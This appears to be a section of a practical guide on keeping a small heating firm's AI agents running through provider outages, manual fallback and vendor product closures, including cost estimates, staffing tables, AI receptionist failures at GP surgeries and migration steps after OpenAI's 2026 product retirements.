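The quote script is the heating firm's only agent that could switch providers by itself. Its author would need to set up four things before an outage:

1. **A routing layer.** This is software that receives each request and passes it to one provider or the other. It can be a few lines in the script or a service that another company runs.
2. **Instructions that work on both models.** The author runs the same test cases on each and adjusts the wording where the answers differ. The tests should include the tools, since the second model may fill in a parts lookup differently.
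3. **Separate accounts.** The second provider needs its own key, a working payment card and enough allowance for a day's quotes. A key that nobody has used for a year may turn out to have expired.
4. **A trigger.** The author decides in advance what counts as a failure, for example three errors within five minutes, and when to go back.

The trigger should wait before switching back to the main provider. OpenAI's service first recovered on July 23, but its infrastructure provider's automatic defences against attack then cut off traffic again. In another outage that month, service returned when OpenAI reversed a faulty update, but a separate bug then caused a second round of errors, according to OpenAI. A script that switched back after one successful request would have failed twice on both days. Waiting for an hour without errors is safer for a script that produces two quotes an hour.

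Switching providers in the middle of a task is risky for any agent that changes things. Like an agent restored from a checkpoint, the second model may have no record of a payment the first one made, and make it again. Tauschek recommends keeping drafts, tool results and the state of each task outside the model provider. A simpler rule for a small firm is to send only new tasks to the second provider and leave interrupted ones for a person. The quote script doesn't need this rule, because restarting a draft does no harm.

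Retries need a limit as well. Tauschek suggests a circuit breaker, a rule in the software that stops all requests to a failing service for a set time. Without one, a script may repeat the same request throughout the outage and leave the firm paying for a burst of duplicate drafts when service returns.

### What a second provider costs

The routing layer can also cause outages. If the heating firm rents a routing service that is down 0.1% of the time, it loses 130 minutes in 90 days to router outages, four times the 32 minutes in which both model providers are down. The total of about 160 minutes is still a quarter of what the firm would lose with one provider. If the router is down 0.5% of the time, the firm pays for it without gaining any uptime. The routing company also handles all customer details sent through its service.

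Tauschek advises companies to run their own routing software, with a spare in case it fails. This is sound advice for a bank, but a twelve-person firm would do better to put the code that switches providers inside the script, where it can fail only if the script does. Somebody still has to understand that code when it goes wrong.

Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour and needs 16 hours to build and test the switch, for a total of $1,600. Testing the backup model once a year and checking the account for ten minutes a month takes about four hours of office time a year, which costs $100.

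A provider that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If outages are spread evenly around the clock, about ten of those hours fall within the office's 40-hour week and would delay about 20 quotes. Writing each by hand might take twenty minutes, so the year's outages cost the firm about $160. After the $100 for upkeep, the switch saves $60 a year and takes 27 years to pay for itself.

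Outages seem to be more common in busy hours, so assuming an even spread understates their cost. If all 44 hours of outages fell in office hours, they would affect about 80 quotes and cost nearly $700, and the switch would pay for itself in about three years. But most quotes can wait an afternoon at no cost. The heating firm should leave the quote script with one provider and accept the delays.

A backup provider is much easier to justify for the phone agent, because callers don't wait. In ten office hours of outage a year, the agent would miss nearly 60 calls. If one in ten of those callers books with a competitor, the firm loses about six jobs. Only the vendor can add a second provider to a packaged agent, but the firm can ask which model the agent uses, what takes over when that model fails, and when the vendor last tested the backup. If the vendor has no backup, the firm can divert calls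 to its own staff during an outage.

Whether a firm can switch providers for an agent made in a builder depends on the builder. OpenAI's builder uses OpenAI's models, so the firm has no second provider. In Make, the owner of a scenario picks its model, so the office manager could keep a second copy of an agent, connected to another company's model and switched off. During an outage she would turn off the first copy before turning on the second, because if both were running, each customer might get two replies and two refunds. The second copy is cheap, but somebody has to update it whenever the first one changes, and it is useless if Make itself is down.

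The delay is often tolerable for the email agent, because most outages last a few hours and a customer who writes at midnight doesn't expect an answer before breakfast. A second copy of the agent with another provider may be worth having for a long outage in January, provided it has the same refund cap and the office manager has run the thirty test emails on it.

### A model on the firm's own computer

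Notebookcheck argues that a model on the user's own hardware is a more dependable backup than a second subscription. The model would have to be open-weight, meaning that its maker publishes it for anyone to download and run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, is free and needs a computer with at least 24 GB of graphics memory. An ordinary office machine has less than that, but a single well-equipped desktop is enough. Notebookcheck concedes that such models don't match the large cloud ones.

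Only code that calls a model can easily switch to a local one. The heating firm could point the quote script at a model running on an office computer, which would keep working during an AI provider's outage. Fifteen quotes a day is a light load for it. The script still needs parts prices and past jobs, so if those are in a cloud system, the firm should keep a recent copy in the office. Otherwise, a broken internet connection would stop the script even though the model was running.

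A provider also can't retire a local model. Once the firm has a version that passes its tests, it can keep using that version for as long as the computer lasts. But somebody has to install it, apply security updates and repair it. A firm that would have to hire a programmer for this is unlikely to recover the money by avoiding a few dozen late quotes.

A small local model should not take over refunds. The small models in Sah and colleagues' tests often repeated actions when confirmations were missing, and confirmations tend to go missing during an outage. Drafting quotes is safer, since the office checks every one. A local backup is most realistic for a firm that already owns a suitable computer, has an employee who likes looking after it, and would rather send out a rougher draft today than a better one tomorrow.

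## Doing the work by hand when the agent is off

A second provider or a local model can keep some of the work automated. If the firm has neither, or if the office manager has switched an agent off herself, people have to do the work by hand. The heating firm's three agents do about 14 hours of office work a day, and the two people in the office already have their own work to do.

Government guidance calls the substitute a manual workaround. The *Business Continuity Planning Process Diagram*, archived U.S. government advice for businesses, gives the example of staff who take orders by phone when the order system fails. If they have paper order forms, they can carry on until the system returns without losing an order. The heating firm would need to prepare seven things:

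1. Rank the agents' tasks by how long each can wait.
2. Name a person and a substitute for each task.
3. Keep contacts, prices, scripts and open cases where staff can read them without the agent.
4. Set up call diversion with the phone company, outside the agent vendor's system.
5. Write the message that will tell customers what to expect.
6. Print a log for work done by hand.
7. Agree what staff must check before they restart the agent.

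### How long each task can wait

Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest a firm can accept being without normal service. Defend ND's *Business Continuity Planning Guide*, which North Dakota provides for schools, cities and counties, includes in this downtime the time spent checking the restored system and clearing the backlog. If a payroll system takes 24 hours to restore and staff need another eight to catch up, the interruption lasts 32 hours.

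Firms also measure tolerable data loss in time. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, from the agency that runs Medicare, defines the recovery point by the age of the latest backup when a system fails. If the heating firm copies its calendar at midnight and it fails at three in the afternoon, the firm loses the bookings made in those 15 hours.

Defend ND suggests rating the harm after 8 hours, 24 hours, three days, a week and a month. Eight hours is far too long for a phone line, so the heating firm should also use the shortest band in the U.S. government's *Business Impact Analysis Worksheet*, which is under one hour. It might settle on these limits:

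| Task | Longest tolerable interruption | Tolerable data loss | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls and bookings | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Office assistant, then the owner |
| Emails about today's visits or a home without heat | 2 hours | 1 hour | Office manager |
| Other emails | 24 hours | 1 day | Office manager |
| Refunds | 3 working days | None | Office manager, then the owner |
| Quotes | 2 working days | 1 day | Whoever is free |

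The nightly export that protects the job records is enough for quotes and routine emails, but the calendar needs an hourly copy. An hour's bookings come from about six calls, so if they were lost, the office could ring those customers back using the phone company's call list. The firm must not lose any record of a refund because it might pay the customer twice, but the payment service's ledger already provides a separate record.

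If routine email can wait at most 24 hours, the office has to start answering it by hand sooner than that, because the backlog takes time to clear. Suppose only the email agent fails, at two in the afternoon, and nobody opens the mailbox until eight the next morning, when 90 messages are waiting. Two people giving half their time can answer 20 an hour while five more arrive, so they need six hours to catch up and finish at two, exactly at the 24-hour limit.

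### What two people can cover

The table shows the work to be done by hand if all three agents stop during office hours. It assumes that calls and quotes arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and emails evenly over 24 hours.

| Work | Daily volume | Minutes each | Staff hours per day | Staff hours in a three-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 45 | 4 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Emails | 120 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
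| Quotes | 15 | 20 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Total | | | 14 | 3.75 |

If dispatching engineers, ordering parts and paying bills take half of each person's day and can't wait, the two of them have three staff hours to spare in a three-hour outage. Calls and emails take just under two of those hours, which leaves time for three of the six or so quotes. The rest can wait until the afternoon.

A full day without the agents is harder because the office has 14 hours of work and only eight hours to do it. Calls take three hours. Reading and sorting 120 emails at half a minute each takes another hour, and answering the 40 most urgent takes two. That leaves two hours, which is enough for six quotes. The office has to postpone the other 80 emails and nine quotes, but it can hand most of them back to the agents if they are working the next morning.

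If one of the two is on holiday, only four hours are available. The other can only answer the phone and sort the email, which is why the owner is on the list for calls. The *Process Diagram* warns that manual work may require reassigning staff or bringing in temporary help. For the heating firm, that could mean keeping an engineer in the office, who would then miss their visits, or arranging in advance for a human answering service.

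Daily totals also don't show how busy the worst half hour is. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Cellan-Jones describes a West London doctors' surgery where 25 people used to ring at eight in the morning, for about five minutes each. Two receptionists would need just over an hour to answer them all, whereas an AI receptionist can answer them all at once. On the first freezing morning of the winter, the heating firm might get 15 calls in half an hour. At four minutes each, the calls would keep both people on the phone for the whole half hour. The office should have voicemail on the line and ring people back in order of urgency, starting with homes that have no heat.

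### What to keep on paper

*Business Continuity Plan* (2020), a template from the U.S. government's Ready campaign, has space for vendors' emergency phone numbers and recommends keeping printed copies and a copy on a secure USB drive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice and wants plans to cover how staff will communicate without work email, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. The heating firm's office could text the engineers if it keeps their numbers outside the system that failed.

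One folder could hold the phone numbers, the price list, the refund rules and a script for callers who smell gas. These change rarely, so it is enough to reprint them monthly and add a new page whenever a price or rule changes. The list of the day's visits needs printing every morning. The folder will contain customers' addresses, so it belongs in a locked drawer.

Open cases are the hardest part to keep up to date because some may exist only in the agent's memory or the builder's run history. If the email agent promises Mrs Jones a call on Thursday and the builder goes down on Wednesday, nobody in the office will know to call her. The firm can avoid this by having the agent write every promise and its due date in the job record, and by printing a list of the promises due.

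### Keeping control of the phone number

A firm can connect its phone line to an AI receptionist by diverting calls or by porting the number, which moves the number to the AI vendor or the vendor's phone carrier. The firm can cancel a diversion itself, but if it has ported the number, it depends on the vendor or the vendor's carrier to redirect calls.

NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) urges doctors' surgeries to think carefully before porting a number to a company that isn't their contracted phone supplier. Part of the reason is specific to the health service, which sets national requirements for surgeries' phone systems. The advice also tells surgeries to agree beforehand how the phone company and the AI vendor will keep calls going if the AI system fails, and who will deal with which faults. It warns that diverting calls to an outside company may cost extra.

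The heating firm should keep its number with its current phone provider, divert calls to the agent, and write the cancellation code on the front of the folder. It should also decide where calls will go once the diversion is cancelled. If the desk phones rely on the office internet and it is down, calls need to go to a mobile.

### Telling customers

Customers who don't know about a delay will make more work. Someone who emails at nine and hears nothing may ring at eleven, and the office then spends four minutes on the call as well as three on the email. An automatic reply can prevent some of these calls. The office manager should set it up in the mailbox, since any reply the agent sends will stop when the agent does. It could say that staff are answering email by hand, that routine replies will take until the next working day, and that anyone without heat should ring.

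The phone greeting can be just as short. Both messages should give a time that the office can meet, but neither needs to mention AI or explain the fault.

### Recording the work and restarting the agent

The *Process Diagram* recommends forms for collecting information and a control log, which records each transaction and its progress. The heating firm needs one line for each call or refund, giving the time, the customer, the job number, what the office promised, any amount paid and a box to tick once somebody has entered it in the computer. Email replies need no separate record if staff send them from the usual mailbox.

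Reconciliation means making the computer records match what people did while the agent was off. If staff skip it, the agent works from outdated records. Suppose the office books a customer's visit for ten o'clock on Thursday but writes it only on paper. When the phone agent is turned back on, it finds that slot free in the calendar and gives it to somebody else. Similarly, the email agent could refund a customer whom the office manager has already refunded by hand.

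ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), the U.S. health department's safety checklist for electronic health records, recommends written procedures for the orderly stopping and restarting of data exchange between systems. It also calls for procedures to identify patients accurately before, during and after an outage. A heating firm with two customers called Smith on the same street has a milder version of this identification problem, which it can solve with job numbers.

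The office should restart the agents in this order:

1. Enter the paper bookings and cancellations in the calendar, then divert calls back to the phone agent.
2. Match the refunds in the log against the payment ledger, and note each one in the job record.
3. Mark the emails that staff have answered, and take out any that are urgent or out of date.
4. Clear the email agent's queue, switch it on and read its first ten replies.

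After a full day of working by hand, the log might hold 20 bookings and 10 refunds. At one minute for each booking and two for each refund, entering and matching them takes 40 minutes. The office should count that time as part of the interruption, as Defend ND does.

### Callers the agent cannot help

Some customers need a person even when the agent is running normally. In 2026 a doctors' surgery in South Yorkshire withdrew an AI receptionist called Emma after a 71-year-old patient recovering from a stroke failed to get past it while trying to book an appointment. She said she had tried five times. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, traces the story to BBC reporting and to an opinion piece in Inc. magazine by Tomas Gorny, who runs the business communications company Nextiva.

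The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a patient whose stroke had left her speech fragmented and her right side weak. Emma, the AI receptionist, told her not to use the speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. The patient moved to another surgery.

Corbeels notes that the reporting doesn't establish how often such failures happen or whether other patients had the same trouble. The Next Web gives some evidence on the second point. It quotes another patient who had given up trying to book, and the local patient watchdog, Healthwatch Rotherham, which found that Emma coped poorly with regional accents and speech impediments. Neither article gives a failure rate. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that callers can ask for a person at any point, and that over nine in ten patients have noticed an improvement. Even if that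 is right, and the same share applied to the heating firm's 45 daily calls, as many as four callers a day might see no improvement.

The vendor's figures may not show the firm who those callers are. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes a patient in serious pain whom the system could not understand. It told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The surgery's reports would count that call as answered, so the surgery could miss it. The Healthwatch report can't show how common such calls are, because people tend to contact Healthwatch when something has gone wrong.

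Much of what patients disliked depended on settings that the surgery could change. Surgeries can adjust how many times a caller must ask for a person and which words trigger a transfer. They can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a receptionist. Almost no patients knew about the list, and at some surgeries they could ask to join it only by email or online form, which excluded many of the people it was meant for.

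The heating firm should set its phone agent to transfer a caller after one request, or after failing to understand the caller twice, so that people in trouble don't have to guess the right phrase. Customers should be able to join the direct list by telling an engineer during a visit. Each day, somebody in the office should look for calls that ended without a booking, a message or a transfer, and ring those people back. Ringing three people back would take about 12 minutes.

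Transferring calls to staff helps only if someone answers. At the West London surgery, patients learned to force Emma to put them through, and the queues for the receptionists grew again. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a surgery where patients who couldn't use Emma arrived before opening time and took all the same-day appointments, leaving none for people on the phone. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, so those patients lost the one booking method that had worked for them. It has since switched Emma off. A heating firm's customers would more likely ring an engineer's mobile, and an engineer who books a visit without telling the office may choose a time that the agent has already given to another customer.

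### Whether anyone can still take over

The capacity figures are based on a firm that still has two people in the office who know the work. Healthwatch Doncaster found two surgeries that had cut no reception posts after bringing in an AI receptionist. One of them still employs eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients. Surgeries like these still have the staff to answer calls themselves when the agent is off.

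Others bought the system because they lacked staff. The West London surgery was getting 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July. At five minutes each, those calls would take 29 to 33 hours a day, or full-time work for about four people. The Post's *South West medical centre introduces AI bot to answer phone calls* quotes a surgery that introduced Emma partly because of staff illness. If the agent fails, surgeries like these may have nobody to spare for the phones.

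Hiring takes too long to help in an outage. A new receptionist at the West London surgery needs six to eight weeks of training, according to Cellan-Jones. When the surgery decided to drop Emma, it had to give two months' notice, which was just long enough to train somebody who started at once. A firm that replaces an office worker with an agent should expect a gap of that length if it changes its mind.

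People who stay may still get out of practice. The surgeries offer little evidence on this, because Emma took messages while receptionists kept reading the requests and booking the appointments. The heating firm's email agent, however, decides on refunds and pays them by itself. The office manager wrote its rules and could probably take over immediately, but an assistant who joined after the agent was introduced has never decided on a refund. A page of rules won't cover every case.

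If a person had to approve refunds over $100, staff would get some practice on about three real cases a day. The office manager and the assistant could take turns. Checking quotes is less useful practice for writing them, because the script has already found the parts and the past jobs. Writing one quote a week each from scratch would take 40 minutes and cost about $17 a week, or nearly $900 a year. That is a lot for a skill the office needs for only a few dozen quotes a year. One quote a month each would cost about $200 a year. Answering the phone matters more because calls can't wait, but people who already talk to customers all day are unlikely to forget how.

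### When waiting is cheaper

Defend ND offers two tests for what a continuity plan can leave out. The first is whether stopping a task for two weeks would break the law, endanger anyone, lose significant money or cause other essential work to fail. The second is whether somebody else could do the task for a while, a manual workaround exists, or the task could wait without serious problems building up. Defend ND also warns against calling everything essential, because the plan would then give nothing priority.

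Of the heating firm's tasks, quotes are the best one to delay. Writing a day's 15 quotes by hand takes five hours and costs $125, while the script could draft them the next morning for almost nothing. If each lost customer costs the firm $420, waiting is cheaper as long as the firm loses fewer than about one customer in fifty to the delay. A homeowner planning a new boiler for the summer will probably wait a day. Somebody whose boiler broke down last night may be asking three firms for a price, so the office should write that quote by hand.

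Refunds can usually wait too, and postponing them makes the restart safer. Staff have to match each refund they pay by hand against the ledger, and the agent could pay it again. A customer who waits two days for $90 may be annoyed, but a short note saying when the refund will come will satisfy most people.

Overnight email costs the most to cover by hand. About 60 messages arrive between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. They take three hours to answer, but answering them as they arrive would mean paying someone $300 to stay for all twelve hours. The firm should let the messages wait until morning and put the on-call engineer's number in the automatic reply for anyone whose heating fails overnight.

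## Replacing an agent when the vendor closes or changes the product

When a vendor closes a product, the firm loses the agent permanently and has to choose, build and test another one, whereas in an outage it can work by hand until the agent comes back. Before the closing date, it also has to copy whatever it wants to keep, because nobody may be able to open the old product afterwards.

OpenAI closed two products for building agents in the second half of 2026 and plans to retire a third, custom GPTs, on December 11.

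| | Assistants API | Agent Builder | Custom GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | August 2025 | June 3, 2026 | September 11, 2026 |
| Closing date | August 26, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | December 11, 2026, later for some large customers |
| Length of notice | A year | 180 days | 91 days |
| What customers could take | Instructions and tool descriptions by hand, conversations through code | The workflow, as code | Instructions, files and connected apps |
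| What they had to rebuild | The software that runs the tools | Hosting, logins, permissions | Custom connections, sharing |
| What they lost | Conversations they had not saved | The diagram, and any workflow they had not exported | Unpublished drafts, the choice of model |

### The Assistants API

OpenAI's Assistants API let programmers store an assistant's instructions, choice of model, list of tools and conversations on OpenAI's computers. In the forum thread *Deprecation Notice*, a customer of the business software company Zoho posted a notice from OpenAI saying that the API would keep working for another year but would get no new features or models. The customer asked what this meant for people who used the API through Zoho.

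Some people affected never got a notice. In the OpenAI forum thread *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a developer said that clients managed their assistants in OpenAI's dashboard, where nothing on the main screen mentioned a closure. Another member found a "Learn more" button, but it appeared only when someone edited or created an assistant. The member added that OpenAI had probably also emailed the account's owner.

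Others in the thread couldn't find an export function either. One advised copying the instructions and tool descriptions by hand. Another had moved to the replacement and found that it no longer accepted Word documents, which the product's users had been uploading for the assistant to summarise. The developer now had to convert each one to PDF.

Programmers also had to write code for tasks that OpenAI used to handle, such as running the tools a model calls, retrying failed steps and trimming long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the command that retrieved old conversations no longer works, so customers have only the messages they stored themselves.

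OpenAI told customers to turn each assistant into a reusable prompt in its dashboard, then closed that feature on November 30. A developer who followed that advice on the last day assistants were available would have had to move again 96 days later.

### Agent Builder and its testing tool

Agent Builder was a canvas on which people designed an agent by connecting boxes. It was separate from ChatGPT's workspace agents, which OpenAI still offers. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced Agent Builder on October 6, 2025, and included praise from early customers. One of them, the payments company Ramp, reported that work that once took months had taken a couple of hours. Eight months after that announcement, OpenAI said it would close Agent Builder.

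Before November 30, customers could open a workflow and copy it as code. They could then run the code themselves with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for programmers, or paste it into ChatGPT and ask for a workspace agent that did the same job. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* warned that the process did not "guarantee that every behavior transfers unchanged". Workflows that depended on fixed rules were especially likely to change when they became workspace agents.

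An Agent Builder diagram can force a step to happen, whereas a workspace agent works from written instructions. Suppose the heating firm had built its email agent in Agent Builder, with a branch that sent every refund over $200 to the office manager. In a workspace agent, that branch might become just a sentence in the instructions, so the firm would need to set the limit again outside the model.

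Running the exported code keeps the fixed steps but requires a server. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), a developer with several clients said that running the server would make the product uneconomic. Another member replied that one program could serve all the clients, with each client's instructions stored as data.

The running costs were small. The developer rented a server from IBM that took almost 20 seconds to start after a period without use, and estimated that keeping it running would cost $15 to $30 a month. Another member got a similar program to start in about three seconds on Amazon's cloud, based on a simple test request, but still wrote that Agent Builder had been much easier. Both could write server software, which nobody in the heating firm's office can do.

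Customers who missed the deadline cannot export anything. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder*, revised after the closure, tells them to rebuild from whatever notes and tests they have. They need to work out what each branch of the old agent did, including when a tool failed or a user refused an action.

OpenAI closed Evals, the product that held customers' test cases, on the same day, just when customers needed to compare an old agent with its replacement. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that Evals had been read-only since October 31. He warns that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, because the software that releases new versions may still report no problems. OpenAI recommends a different testing tool, Promptfoo.

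### Custom GPTs

Many custom GPTs are only chatbots, but some act in other systems through ready-made connections ("apps") or connections that someone sets up for a particular service ("actions"). OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which combine instructions, files and apps.

The retirement of custom GPTs affects every ChatGPT plan, but the details differ, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that people on personal plans can no longer create custom GPTs. For affected Enterprise customers, creation ended on October 26. Existing GPTs will close later for Enterprise customers with an approved extension and for certain government workspaces. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gave their closing date as February 11, 2027, but by December 4 it had moved to February 28, according to Comms With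 AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*. A small firm on the Business plan should assume it has until December 11.

*Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) explains that a custom GPT's retirement date depends on the workspace where it was created, regardless of its users' plan. If a consultant built the heating firm's GPT in the consultant's own account, the firm can't migrate it. The firm has to ask the consultant to migrate it and then share the new plugin, since access to the old GPT doesn't guarantee access to its replacement.

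Owners who have the migration button can quickly move a GPT to a plugin. The button copies the instructions, files and apps from the last published version, so unpublished improvements carry over only if the owner publishes them first. According to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026), it doesn't copy custom actions, the chosen model or the sharing settings, and the new plugin is private until its owner shares it. Past chats stay in each user's ChatGPT history, according to Januschewsky's *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (2026).

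OpenAI allows a GPT to use apps or actions but not both, so a GPT that migrates keeps all its connections if it uses apps and loses them all if it uses actions. Digital Matters advises owners of GPTs with actions to start at once, because rebuilding an action takes a developer and, according to OpenAI's current documentation, a server that follows the Model Context Protocol. A firm whose GPT uses an action to connect to its booking system could migrate it, see a plugin with the right name and instructions, and discover later that the plugin can't book anything.

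Choosing Google would only have delayed a closure. Google also plans to replace Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs, no sooner than March 1, 2027 for business customers, according to Comms With AI.

### When a supplier's supplier closes

A firm may not know that it depends on a product that is being shut down. OpenWidget, which provides chat windows for websites, let customers connect assistants made with OpenAI's Assistants API. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told them that the company would not support OpenAI's replacement for the API. OpenWidget switched off the connection on August 25, a day before OpenAI closed the API.

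After that, customers could no longer see their assistant's chat history in OpenWidget. The company advised them to export it from their OpenAI accounts before August 26, which left about a day for anyone who noticed only when the feature disappeared. OpenAI's guide uses a program to fetch each conversation by its identifier. A shop owner without a programmer would have found that hard to arrange in a day.

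OpenWidget last updated its notice on August 19, six days before the switch-off. It may have told customers earlier, and it says it wanted to give them plenty of notice. OpenAI gave its direct customers a year's notice, but a firm that buys from one of those customers gets only as much of it as that supplier passes on. OpenWidget also suggested a replacement assistant made by its own team. It may be a good product, but a vendor closing a feature has a reason to recommend something else it sells, so a customer should compare it with others.

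A vendor that runs out of money may give no useful notice. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps that it said it built with the help of AI, and offered to host them. It had raised more than $450 million, but in May 2025 it announced that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender took about $37 million from its accounts. Press reports said it owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft for cloud computing.

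A customer could not have seen those debts by using the product, which might have worked perfectly until the week of the announcement. Builder.ai sold apps rather than agents, but an agent hosted on a vendor's computers also stops running when nobody pays for those computers. The people handling an insolvency may lack the money or staff to help customers export anything, so a firm can count only on the copies it made while the vendor was healthy.

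### What moves to a new product

Text and files move easily. Whatever the old agent learned, or had permission to do, usually doesn't.

| Part | How well it moves | What the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Easily, though a new model may need different wording | The full text |
| Documents | Easily | The original files |
| Connections | Poorly, since somebody must log in and set permissions again | A list of apps, accounts and limits |
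| Memory | Rarely | Promises and customer notes in the job records |
| Tuned behaviour | Not at all | Real cases with the right answers |
| Conversation history | Usually only as an archive | A dated export |
| Phone number | Easily if the firm diverts calls, slowly if the vendor holds it | The diversion codes |

Copying by hand works for the top two rows. *Illinois ChatGPT EDU Setup*, a help page from Gies College of Business, tells staff who are changing workspaces to save the contents of each field in a custom GPT and paste them into a new one. This might take ten minutes for a GPT with a page of instructions and three files.

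Tuned behaviour is the hardest part to see. Over a year, the office manager may have added twenty short corrections to the email agent's instructions, each in response to a mistake the model made. A different model may make different mistakes, so some of the corrections may be useless and a few could do harm. She can copy all twenty to the new agent, but she won't know which still work until she tests them.

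Conversation history is more useful to the firm as a record than as input for the new agent. If a customer disputes what the phone agent promised in March, the office needs the transcript, even if no other product can import it. The firm can save transcripts in an ordinary document or spreadsheet.

### What open standards carry across

Shared formats make moving somewhat easier. One is the skill, a text file of instructions, usually named SKILL.md, that an assistant loads along with any reference files when a task needs it. Comms With AI reports that Google and Microsoft both base their skills on this format and that Claude accepts skill files too. When a custom GPT becomes a plugin, its instructions become a skill. A firm that writes its refund rules as a skill could therefore use nearly the same file in several products.

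The products may still handle the file differently. A skill can include small programs as well as text. Januschewsky notes that ordinary ChatGPT chats can read a plugin's reference files but don't currently run its programs. A skill that uses a program to calculate a call-out charge might work in one product, while in another the model might estimate the charge instead.

The Model Context Protocol does a similar job for connections. If the heating firm's booking system has a server that follows the protocol, any agent product that supports the protocol can use the same list of actions, such as "create booking", so nobody has to write the connection again. But the firm still has to log in, decide which actions the agent may take, set any limits and check that the new model uses the actions correctly.

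Exported code can still depend on the original vendor. The code from Agent Builder was in Python or TypeScript, which run almost anywhere, but it relied on OpenAI's library. In a forum thread about the closure of OpenAI's prompts, also titled *Deprecation notice*, one member advised a developer to estimate the work of moving to Google's Gemini before attempting it. The member thought that learning a new library, changing how the model calls its tools and adjusting every prompt would take more work than staying with OpenAI and migrating.

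None of these formats transfers memory, logins or approval settings. They would save the heating firm perhaps an hour of copying, plus several hours of programming if the agent uses a custom connection. They don't shorten the testing, which is much of the work.

### The replacement procedure

The office manager should begin when the notice arrives, and can do the first two steps before any notice comes:

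1. **Inventory.** List every agent, who looks after it, what it connects to and which companies it depends on.
2. **Export.** Copy the instructions, documents, settings and history to the firm's own drive, and open the copies to check them.
3. **Choose a new product.** Ask how to get the firm's data out again before putting any in.
4. **Rebuild the connections.** Create new credentials with only the permissions the agent needs, and set the spending caps.
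5. **Test on saved real cases.** Use the fixed test emails and a fresh sample, with refunds turned off.
6. **Run both in parallel.** Let the old agent act while the new one only drafts.
7. **Cut over.** Stop the old agent, clear its queue, and then let the new one act.
8. **Revoke the old credentials.** Check that nothing else uses them, then cancel the subscription.

The inventory should include the suppliers behind each product. OpenWidget's customers could have listed the OpenAI Assistants API in the entry for their chat window because they had connected it themselves, but a firm using a packaged agent has to ask the vendor. The inventory should also record which account owns each agent, since only a GPT's creator or a workspace administrator can migrate it individually.

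In step 6, only one agent may have permission to act. For the email agent, the new product needs permission to read the mailbox and write drafts, but not to send them or access the payment service. Each day somebody compares a few of its drafts with what the old agent sent. That person needs to know the firm's rules, because the old agent is not always right when the two differ.

Two phone agents can't answer the same call, so a firm can't test a new one by running it alongside the old one on the same calls. Staff could instead ring the new agent and ask it the awkward questions that real callers have asked, then divert calls to it for one quiet hour a day and read the transcripts.

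The firm should switch to the new agent at least two weeks before the old product closes. If the new agent does badly with live customers, the firm can go back to the old one while somebody fixes the problem. For the same reason, it should pause the old agent but keep its credentials in place for the first few days after the switch. After that the credentials are only a risk, because the old vendor could still use a forgotten login to get into the firm's mailbox.

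### The heating firm's hours

The figures below are illustrative and based on the heating firm's volumes and guesses about how long each step takes. A firm with tidier records would need less time, and one whose agent uses several custom connections could need far more.

| Staff hours | Quote script | Email agent | Phone agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and export | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Choosing a product | 1 | 6 | 8 |
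| Rebuilding instructions and connections | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Tests on saved cases | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Parallel running | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Cut-over and revoking credentials | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 35 | 25 |

The email agent takes longest to replace because it can pay out money unsupervised. Parallel running takes ten hours, since someone compares 15 drafts each working day for four weeks, at two minutes each. The phone agent needs little rebuilding, since the firm controls only a few of its settings, but choosing a vendor takes a day of calls and demonstrations.

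A programmer would spend ten hours rebuilding the quote script at $100 an hour. Office staff would do all the other work at $25 an hour. Replacing the script would cost $1,200, the email agent $875 and the phone agent $625.

These are modest sums, but the office manager has other work. If she can spare three hours a week, replacing the email agent would take her about 12 weeks and the phone agent a little over eight. The 13 weeks' notice for custom GPTs would be just enough to replace an agent like the email agent if she started on the day of the announcement. If she saw the announcement two weeks late, she would miss the deadline unless she dropped other work. Agent Builder's notice of nearly 26 weeks would be enough to replace all three agents one after another, which would take about 23 weeks.

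Six days would not be enough. The 35 hours of work would take the office manager most of a working week even if she did nothing else, and there would be no time for four weeks of parallel running. She would have to launch the new agent with refunds turned off and approve them herself until she trusted it.

A sudden insolvency would be worse, because the office would have to answer the email by hand while it built a replacement. Answering a week's 840 messages at three minutes each takes 42 hours, but the two office staff can free only about 40 hours a week between them. They would have no time to build the replacement unless the owner helped or they left routine messages unanswered. If the office manager had kept a spare copy of the agent with another provider in case of outages, she could use it while she looked for a permanent replacement.

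### Whether builders are worth the cost of leaving

Agent builders are cheap to start with. Suppose the office manager made the email agent in 12 hours, at a cost of $300, and a programmer would have needed 40 hours, or $4,000, to write it as code. The builder saved the firm $3,700. At $875 for each replacement, that saving would cover four changes of builder. If the firm joined each builder at launch and each closed after 14 months, as Agent Builder did, the fourth change would come after nearly five years.

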